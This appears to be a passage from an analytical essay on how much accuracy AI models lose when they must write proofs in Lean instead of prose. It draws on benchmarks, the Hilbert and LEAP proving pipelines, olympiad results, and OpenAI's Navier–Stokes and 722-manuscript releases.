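Translation is hard partly because prose proofs omit steps. One of the basic problems concerns functions f from integers to integers that satisfy f(2x) + 2f(y) = f(f(x + y)) for all x and y. In the prose proof, the model defines g(x) = f(x) − f(0) and shows that g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y). It then cites "standard induction" for g(x) = kx when x ≥ 0 and handles negative numbers in a line. The Lean proof needs worked steps for both the induction and the negative cases.

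Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProofGap* that solutions in analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits and integrals, often depend on unstated conditions, for example that an expression isn't zero or that a series converges. A reader who knows the subject supplies these conditions, but in Lean the solver must prove them.

Lean proofs can also fail because of type errors. A mathematician treats the length of an interval and the value of a function as the same kind of number. In Lean, the size of a set has a special number type that includes infinity, and a proof fails if it mixes this type with ordinary real numbers without converting them. Pu and colleagues found this to be the most common type error in their models' proofs.

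A Lean proof also relies on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems, and must cite each theorem by its exact name. Models often invent plausible names for theorems that don't exist, or cite a real theorem without opening the section of the library that contains it. These errors and unfinished proofs accounted for most of the failures that Pu and colleagues examined.

Some subjects have little support in Lean. Olympiad geometry is hard to formalise without special tools. In Kung and colleagues' main comparison, none of the seven systems proved more than one of the six basic geometry problems or more than one of the eight advanced ones.

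Models also have little training data. Jana and colleagues note that most datasets pairing prose with Lean contain only statements. They assembled 38,900 pairs that include both statements and proofs. New versions of Lean don't always accept code written for old ones, so some of the code a model has learned to write may no longer compile.

Training data seems to matter a great deal. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model whose training included many Lean proofs, proved 4 of Pu and colleagues' 100 undergraduate theorems in Lean, with 32 attempts at each. GLM-5.1, which is much stronger in prose, proved 1.

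### Ninety proofs in prose and one in Lean

Pu and colleagues' benchmark gives the clearest comparison of prose and Lean proofs, because the same models attempted the same problems in both. Of its 200 analysis theorems, the 100 in Level I are at undergraduate level, mostly textbook exercises, and the 100 in Level II come from doctoral qualifying exams.

Three openly available models each wrote one prose proof per theorem. GPT-5.5 graded each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, following DeepSeekMath-V2's scheme, and the table counts only proofs that scored 1. In Lean, each model had 32 attempts per theorem, and one success was enough.

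| Model | Level I, prose | Level I, Lean | Level II, prose | Level II, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

GLM-5.1 produced 2 correct proofs in 3,200 attempts on Level I, both of the same theorem. (This is the only count consistent with the benchmark's published success rates for 1, 8 and 32 attempts.) GLM-5.1 was the best model in prose, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking was the best in Lean.

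Stronger models did somewhat better in Lean but still failed on most theorems. The benchmark's main score, Pass@8, estimates the chance of at least one success in eight attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 16% on Level I and 5% on Level II, Gemini 3.1 Pro 13% and 5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 6% and 3%. The best model built specifically for Lean, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, scored 6.9% and 0.4%. Pu and colleagues report no prose scores for these models.

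The prose scores depend on the judgement of one model, GPT-5.5. The older models that Petrov and colleagues tested badly overrated Olympiad proofs, including their own. GPT-5.5 is much newer and wasn't marking its own work here, but it could still have accepted proofs with hidden flaws. If half the proofs it accepted from GLM-5.1 were wrong, 45 and about 38 would remain, against 1 and 0 in Lean. The difference on Level I would disappear only if GPT-5.5 had wrongly accepted 89 of the 90 proofs.

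Lean got more attempts than prose, so the loss would probably be larger with equal attempts. But the models could write at most 32,000 tokens per attempt. They usually worked out a prose proof before translating it into Lean, so some attempts may have run out of tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common failure on Level II was an unfinished proof.

The comparison shows how much accuracy a user loses today by requiring Lean from GLM-5.1, whose developers trained it mainly for other things. This loss isn't strictly a legibility tax, because nobody trained two copies of the model, one to write prose and the other to write Lean. A copy trained heavily on Lean might lose much less.

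### Two different gaps

Researchers use "gap" to mean either the accuracy a solver loses when its output must be formal or the errors in prose proofs that a formal check would expose. The difference between a prose score and a Lean score usually includes both.

Suppose, for example, that 20 of the 90 prose proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted from GLM-5.1 have serious flaws. GLM-5.1 could prove only one theorem in Lean, so 89 proofs are missing. About 69 of those would be a loss, because the model had a correct argument but couldn't express it in Lean. Losing the other 20 would be a benefit, because Lean would have stopped a reader from relying on a bad proof.

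Expert readers also miss errors. Jana and colleagues give the example of a proof that Kapranov and Voevodsky published in 1989, which Carlos Simpson showed to be wrong in 1998. Terence Tao found a non-trivial mistake in his own 2023 paper while formalising it. Specialists had written both papers with care, so the second gap is unlikely to be zero for a language model.

A failed attempt in Lean doesn't show which gap is responsible. Xie and colleagues note that the prose argument may be wrong, the formal statement may be a mistranslation, or the model may be unable to prove a true and correctly stated goal. To separate the two gaps, someone would have to mark the prose proofs by hand and see which of the sound ones the model could formalise.

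### Single steps and whole exercises

Xie and colleagues took 3,015 exercises from Demidovich's analysis textbook, along with published solutions, and split each solution into single steps for a model to prove in Lean. This produced 26,116 steps, with a median of 7 per exercise.

The model must prove each step as a separate task, given the facts available at that point. Suppose a solution starts from 2(x + 3) = 16, derives x + 3 = 8 and concludes that x = 5. The first task would be to prove x + 3 = 8 from the original equation. The second would be to prove x = 5 from the original equation and x + 3 = 8. The model can use x + 3 = 8 in the second task even if it failed the first.

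On a sample of 280 steps and the 280 exercises they came from, the researchers gave each model eight attempts at every task.

| Model | Single steps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B (built for Lean) | 39.6% | 5.7% |
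| Goedel-V2-8B (built for Lean) | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimina-Distill-8B (built for Lean) | 35.7% | 4.3% |

The best models can therefore justify most individual steps in Lean, at least when someone else has chosen and stated them. If GPT-5.6-sol had an independent 87.9% chance of proving each step, it would complete a seven-step exercise about 40% of the time. Its actual rate was 21.4%. The difficulty of finding the steps and fitting them together probably explains some of the gap.

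The length limit may also account for some of it. Each attempt could use at most 8,192 tokens, which is generous for one step but tight for a whole exercise, especially for a model that reasons at length before it writes any Lean. This might explain why Goedel-V2-8B beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro on whole exercises despite doing much worse on single steps.

The three smaller models also attempted the full set, where they proved 32–35% of the steps and 3–4% of the exercises. They proved at least one step in 72–78% of the exercises they failed, but three-quarters or more of the steps in only about 5% of them.

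The figures come from one textbook, and GPT-5.6-sol wrote the Lean versions of the steps it was later tested on. Other models reviewed these translations and people settled the disputed cases, but the phrasing may still have suited GPT-5.6-sol. Claude Opus 4.8 matched its score on single steps, so any advantage there can't have been large.

Step checks like these could also supply cheap labels for process supervision. Xie and colleagues cite FoVer, an earlier system that generates step labels with formal tools. A successful proof shows that a step follows from the facts before it. A failed proof attempt is less informative, because the step may be correct but the prover too weak to prove it.

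### Planning in prose and filling in the Lean

Since models are good at prose arguments and single Lean steps, an obvious approach is to let them plan in prose and then prove the pieces. Hilbert, a system from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, combines a general reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in its best version, with a smaller model specialised in Lean. It works as follows:

1. The specialised model tries to prove the theorem four times, and Lean checks each attempt.
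2. If they all fail, the reasoning model searches Mathlib for useful theorems, writes a proof in prose and turns it into a Lean outline. The outline states several intermediate claims, each with "sorry" in place of its proof. Lean checks that the theorem would follow if the claims were true.
3. The specialised model tries each claim four times. If it fails, the reasoning model checks whether the claim is true and properly stated, and a bad claim sends the system back to the outline.
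4. The reasoning model tries to write short proofs of the remaining claims, using Lean's error messages to correct them.
5. Any claim still unproved becomes a theorem in its own right and goes back to step 2, up to five levels deep.

The system keeps the solver's strength in prose, but readers don't have to trust the prose. Its Lean-writing part works from another model's argument, like the translator in Kim and Lee's system. But a verifier can accept a translation that leaves out a step, whereas Lean would reject a proof with a missing step.

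LEAP, from Google, uses only a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for both the prose and the Lean. It also writes a prose proof first, then revises its Lean code in response to errors, and splits the theorem into lemmas if that fails. The main difference from Hilbert is that LEAP stores every lemma in one shared graph, so a lemma proved in one branch of the proof is available to all the others, whereas Hilbert handles each branch separately.

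### One theorem split into four lemmas

A problem from Lean-IMO-Bench shows how the splitting works. The task is to prove that for any infinite list of integers c₀, c₁, c₂, … with c₀ not zero, there is some k for which the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + c_kx^k has fewer than k distinct real roots.

LEAP's outline defines K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and chooses k to be K + 1, or 2 if that is larger. It then relies on four lemmas:

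- If the polynomial doesn't have fewer than k distinct real roots, it has exactly k, and its degree is k.
- If k is at least 2 and the polynomial has degree k and k distinct real roots, then k ≤ K.
- The chosen k is at least 2.
- The chosen k is greater than K.

The main proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the polynomial for the chosen k has at least k roots. By the first three lemmas, k ≤ K, which contradicts the fourth. Lean accepts this outline before any of the lemmas has a proof.

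A person would hardly mention the last two lemmas, because they follow directly from the choice of k. Lean needs them because K is an integer that can be negative, while k is a natural number, so the definition has to convert one into the other.

The second lemma contains the real mathematics, and LEAP splits it again, into seven smaller lemmas. For example, if the list starts 6, −5, 1, then for k = 2 the polynomial is 6 − 5x + x², its roots are 2 and 3, and K is 25 − 12 = 13. Each root is assigned the product of all the other roots and the leading coefficient, which is 1 here. That product is 3 for the root 2 and 2 for the root 3, and the sum of their squares is 9 + 4 = 13, the same as K.

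The sum of the squares equals K. The product of the unsquared numbers is a non-zero integer, so the product of the squares is at least 1. The average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean, so the average of the k squares is at least 1. Their sum is therefore at least k, so k ≤ K. Each of the seven lemmas covers one step of this proof, such as the formula for the sum of squares or the inequality about averages.

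Lean can confirm that an outline is valid but not that it is useful. In one of Kung and colleagues' tests, the system expanded the definitions in a goal, then proposed a lemma that reversed this and restated the goal word for word. Lean accepted the outline, and the search looped until its budget ran out. The full system has a model review each outline and reject those that don't make the problem easier. Without that reviewer, it failed on one hard competition problem in eight runs, though it had solved the problem in two runs with the reviewer.

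### Higher scores and much more computing

Both systems raised scores considerably. The table compares each with a model that simply tried to write the whole proof.

| Test | Direct attempts | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 244 school competition problems | 74.6% (4 attempts), 92.2% (8,192 attempts) | Hilbert, 99.2% |
| PutnamBench, 660 university competition problems | 13.4% (184 attempts with self-correction) | Hilbert, 70.0% |
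| Lean-IMO-Bench, 30 basic problems | 20.0% (128 attempts) | LEAP, 83.3% |
| Lean-IMO-Bench, 30 advanced problems | 3.3% (128 attempts) | LEAP, 56.7% |

(The 13.4% is from a slightly smaller version of PutnamBench, with 644 problems.)

Varambally and colleagues cite a human-marked study in which reasoning models solved about 83% of PutnamBench problems in prose. Hilbert's 70.0% is 13 points below that, while direct attempts were 70 points below. The two studies used different models, so the 13 points are only a rough estimate of the remaining loss in accuracy.

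The gain depends heavily on which model does the planning. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hilbert solved only 13.3% of PutnamBench, about the same as the specialised model alone.

Several tests help explain LEAP's gain. On the basic problems, one attempt with up to 20 rounds of correction scored 36.6%, while 128 separate attempts scored 20.0%. The specialised model Goedel-Prover-V2 did slightly worse with corrections than without them, so correction seems to help only models that can interpret error messages. Splitting theorems into lemmas raised Gemini's score to 73.3%, and sharing lemmas between branches raised it to 83.3%. On the advanced problems, sharing lemmas raised the score from 40.0% to 56.7%.

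The extra computing is considerable. On miniF2F problems that needed splitting, Hilbert called its two models an average of 939 times per problem and used about 3.6 million tokens. The hardest problem took 22.8 million. Without the Mathlib search, the averages rose to 1,311 calls and 5.2 million tokens. Kung and colleagues report that LEAP solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, taking from 13 minutes to about two hours per problem and using roughly 28 million tokens in total.

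Hilbert's average is about 400 times the 8,793 tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote per competition problem. That is a tax of around 40,000% under Leike's conversion, well above even the hundredfold tax he thought might be tolerable for alignment research. The comparison is crude, because the models and problems differ and R1 was only giving final answers.

It also leaves out the compute needed to check prose. If each of the half a million analyses in DeepSeekMath-V2's longest searches took just 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the checks would use 500 million tokens, far more than Hilbert's hardest case used. A developer who needs a proof that no one has to reread may therefore use less compute with Lean than with repeated checks by a language model, at least on problems that Lean's library covers well.

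### Programs that come with proofs

The same question arises for software. A solver can write a program, a formal specification of what the program should do, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Tests then serve as the answer key, and the loss would be the share of programs that pass their tests but have no valid proof. *VERINA* (2025) introduces a Lean benchmark for this task and argues that the main difficulties are the same in Dafny and Verus, two languages that rely more on automatic provers. That is a reason to expect a similar pattern, but it is weaker evidence than the matched comparisons in mathematics, and the size of the loss could depend on how much of the proof the automatic provers can supply. Faithfulness is also a problem for software. If the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty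 list meets it, and Lean will accept the proof.

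## Competition and research mathematics with and without machine checking

When the same models attempted the same theorems in prose and in Lean, they failed in Lean on most of the theorems they had proved in prose. Contests and research offer less closely matched comparisons, but they show what companies achieve when they use far more computing on each problem. Google DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with formal systems in 2024 and with a prose system in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of research proofs in prose, many with a Lean version.

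### Silver in Lean, gold in prose

The IMO sets school pupils six problems worth 7 points each. In 2024 DeepMind attempted them with two systems: AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which worked in a symbolic language for geometry. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, DeepMind's later paper on AlphaProof, reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. The four complete solutions earned 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. According to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI matches top students in solving math olympiad problems*, top mathematicians evaluated the solutions, and one more point would have earned gold.

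Experts first translated the problems into formal language by hand for the systems, and the score doesn't reflect that work. According to DeepMind, as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the systems solved one problem in minutes and took up to three days on the others. Only the problem solved in minutes was certainly finished within the students' time limit, so under contest rules the score could have been as low as 7.

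A year later, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI that wrote ordinary prose reached gold standard without tools or internet access. The models read the problems in English, so nobody had to translate them into a formal language. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) gives OpenAI's score as 35 out of 42, for five complete solutions in two sessions of four and a half hours. OpenAI ran this test itself. Three former IMO medallists graded the proofs, and nobody outside the company had confirmed the result when it was announced.

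*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes DeepMind's list of the help it gave its model, a version of Gemini, for the contest. The list includes extra thinking time, good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach IMO questions. An OpenAI researcher said that his company's model had received very little work specific to the IMO.

The 7-point gap between 28 and 35 is not a reliable measure of the accuracy lost by writing in Lean, because the two scores come from different problems and from models a year apart, and OpenAI did not disclose how much computing it used. Jiang and colleagues warn that results from such systems are not directly interchangeable, since the formal language, the way people translate the statements, the library and the computing budget all differ. They make a similar point about systems built for Lean, such as ByteDance's Seed-Prover,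 which report results under their own rules for data, search and evaluation.

Training a model on prose proofs requires a way to grade them. In June 2025, a month before the gold medals, the mathematician Terence Tao said of the long proofs a model would write in training, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025) reports the remark and notes how quickly his doubts became outdated. Lean removes the need for human graders. DeepSeek instead trained a model to grade proofs, and OpenAI did not disclose its method.

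### The Putnam

Solvers may no longer lose points on the Putnam by writing in Lean. LEAP, which writes in Lean, and DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes in prose, both got full or nearly full marks on recent exams.

| System and event | Proofs written in | Result | Who judged them | Time or search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, IMO 2024 | Formal languages | 28 of 42 points | Mathematicians, after the formal check | Minutes to three days per problem |
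| OpenAI's experimental model, IMO 2025 | Prose | 35 of 42 points | Three former medallists | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, IMO 2025 | Prose | 5 of 6 problems | Mathematicians | Up to 16 rounds of revision |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, Putnam 2024 | Prose | 118 of 120 points | Mathematicians | Up to 16 rounds of revision |
| LEAP, Putnam 2025 | Lean | 12 of 12 problems | Lean | 13 minutes to about two hours per problem |

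The Putnam rows differ in year, model and judge, so they can't show that the accuracy loss is zero. On the much larger PutnamBench, the older Hilbert system scored about 13 points below prose solutions. LEAP planned with a newer model and attempted only twelve problems. Together, the two results suggest that the loss has shrunk and that much of the improvement came from computation, at roughly 2.3 million tokens per Putnam problem.

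The Lean project hosts a public leaderboard for harder theorems, to which outside teams submit proofs. Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, led it in September 2026 with 264 problems solved. This is evidence of what formal systems can do, but the leaderboard doesn't score prose proofs, so it can't be used to measure the legibility tax.

### From expert review to a Lean file

Contest problems come with known solutions, and a panel can mark the answers in a day or two. Research proofs are harder to judge. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge in which experts set research-level questions from their own fields. OpenAI concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

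By August OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten research results from an internal version of its Astra model, with formal proofs in Lean. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the results were formalised last. The $2,000 therefore covers only the search, and the cost of producing the Lean versions, which we would need here, is missing.

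### A 166-page proof and 17 hours

The best-documented case came in September, with OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The paper presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

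About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found the argument some 88 hours after the effort began. Formalising it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, adding about a fifth to the time. OpenAI reports about 130 billion output tokens for the whole Navier–Stokes effort but gives no separate figure for the Lean work.

In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John D. Cook (2026) estimated how long people would need to formalise the 166-page paper that OpenAI formalised in 17 hours. He started from a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a 40-hour week, and supposed that a page of research is 20 times harder. This gives 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours, nearly 8,000 times as long as OpenAI needed.

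The ratio overstates the machine's advantage. Cook's factor of 20 is a guess, and he compares hours of one person's labour with elapsed hours, during which many agents may have worked in parallel. Still, even a hundredth of his total would be more than half a year of full-time work, whereas the machine took seventeen hours, or about six minutes a page.

GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version, but the system that found the proof ran on an internal model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable" than Astra. In Kung and colleagues' test, by contrast, a correct prose proof hardly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro to produce a Lean one. Astra is newer and presumably had a far larger budget, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that better models and more computing can overcome the difficulty of writing Lean, at least in areas that Lean's library covers.

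OpenAI already had a formal proof when it made this announcement, and a proof that was hard to formalise might have appeared later or with less publicity. Because of this selection effect, and because the company was very keen to confirm the result, this one success is weak evidence of how often formalisation succeeds.

Lean may also have helped a rival effort search for its proof. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved a related breakdown for the simpler Euler equations in August and verified it in Lean. A reader's comment under Cook's post quotes Anthropic as saying that the effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a tool that tracks which subgoals agents have proved in Lean and which remain open. This account is second-hand, but it fits LEAP's results, where Lean's error messages raised the share of problems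 solved. If a solver uses the checker as it works, the feedback can offset some of the accuracy lost by requiring checkable solutions.

### The Lean proof and the paper can be different proofs

Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the Navier–Stokes result was correct. But that confidence applies to the theorem and doesn't automatically extend to the 166 pages of prose.

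Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a small example in which ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, turned an incorrect prose proof into a valid Lean proof. The prose proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It relied on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being non-negative. That factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the supposed translation would have concluded that the prose proof was sound.

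The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation using the first m + 4 derivatives of the equation's input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker because it assumes more about the input. The two proofs also sum different series. The terms shrink like the third power of the frequency in the paper and like the fourth in the Lean version, which is why the Lean version needs the extra derivative. In a second case, the Lean version of a bound on the fluid's pressure contains a quantity that the paper's bound doesn't, and its proof uses a different argument.

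None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about its correctness. Lean accepted the final theorem, so the weaker lemmas must be strong enough for the Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI answered that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The company's repository describes the Lean files as formalisations of the paper's results, which is a weaker claim than calling them a line-by-line translation.

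Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation has to do, is in general harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. The theorem covers every possible text, so it doesn't show how often a good model mistranslates an ordinary paper. Their examples are more useful for that, but they include only two small exercises and one very large proof, too few to estimate a rate.

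The mismatch matters for the legibility tax because Lean has checked only the formal proof, which few people would want to read, and not the readable prose. A user who only needs to know that the theorem is true loses nothing, but a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's lemmas still has to check it by hand. Kim and Lee's translator has a similar weakness, since it has to preserve only the solver's answer, not its reasoning. Writing the prose from the Lean proof, rather than the reverse, would at least make the text describe the argument that Lean accepted, though somebody would still have to check the description.

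### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can run the model.

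OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain problems, and within a day, on 7 October, it withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and that the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims and hypotheses.

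Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found it in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Fakti also reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results were released without full verification, slightly below the 58% of main results without a Lean proof. The two figures may count different things.

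Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) had been corrected or withdrawn. The true error rate is at least that high and probably well above it, because so few people had read any of the papers by then. Sutherland expects most of the results to turn out right or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs without a Lean check to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Mathematicians also found the papers hard to read. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a formal proof. A 42% rate would predict about twelve formalised papers among the thirty, or three if his count covers only the seven. Either coverage varies widely between fields, or the 42%, which counts main results, overstates the share of manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the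 texts AI slop. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he had seen cited other people's work better than before.

In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. The same writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the release, and its answer called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". The result may still be true, in which case a reasonably strong verifier rejected a correct solution, which is a failure of completeness.

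The colleague's reaction would make sense if the model was not rewarded for writing readable solutions. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company rewarded this model, so the papers aren't evidence for that explanation. OpenAI does seem to have thought that at least one paper needed to be more readable. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that people edited the write-up of a result on the Riemann zeta function to make it easier to read.

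### Lost results or late ones

If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 results (42%) had a Lean proof on the day of publication. A user who accepted only those would have excluded about 216 others.

Only part of that is a loss of accuracy. Some of the 216 are presumably wrong, and users are better off without them. Others are correct and only delayed, since OpenAI has promised to add formalisations as they become available. The lost results are the correct ones that no current system can formalise. A list of the proofs that OpenAI tried and failed to formalise would show how many there are. Sutherland has asked for a similar list of the problems the model failed to solve, of which the company says there are thousands.

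The record suggests that the drawback of machine checking has shifted from lost results towards delay and extra computing, at least for the companies with the strongest models.

Producing a machine-checked version of the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 extra hours and used a weaker model than the one that found the proof. LEAP proved a full set of Putnam problems in Lean. Neither result was compared with prose proofs written by the same model on the same budget, and in both cases the developers chose what to publish.

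Formalisation can also cause a relatively longer delay for easy results than for famous ones. The work it takes depends mostly on the proof's length and how much of its background Lean's library already contains, and much less on how hard the proof was to find. For Navier–Stokes, the search was so large that the Lean stage was small by comparison. For a result that took three hours of thinking, formalising it could easily take more work than the discovery, which may be one reason more than half of the October results came out without a Lean version.

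Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Doing so would have meant a delay in return for soundness. Readers would not have had to look for errors that a machine could catch, though the papers would have been no easier to follow.

OpenAI's next large claim again depends on human checking. In late October it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. Formalising it would take about five days at the Navier–Stokes rate of 17 hours for 166 pages, assuming that the time grows only with length and that Lean's library covers the background equally well. The committee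 has said its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof.
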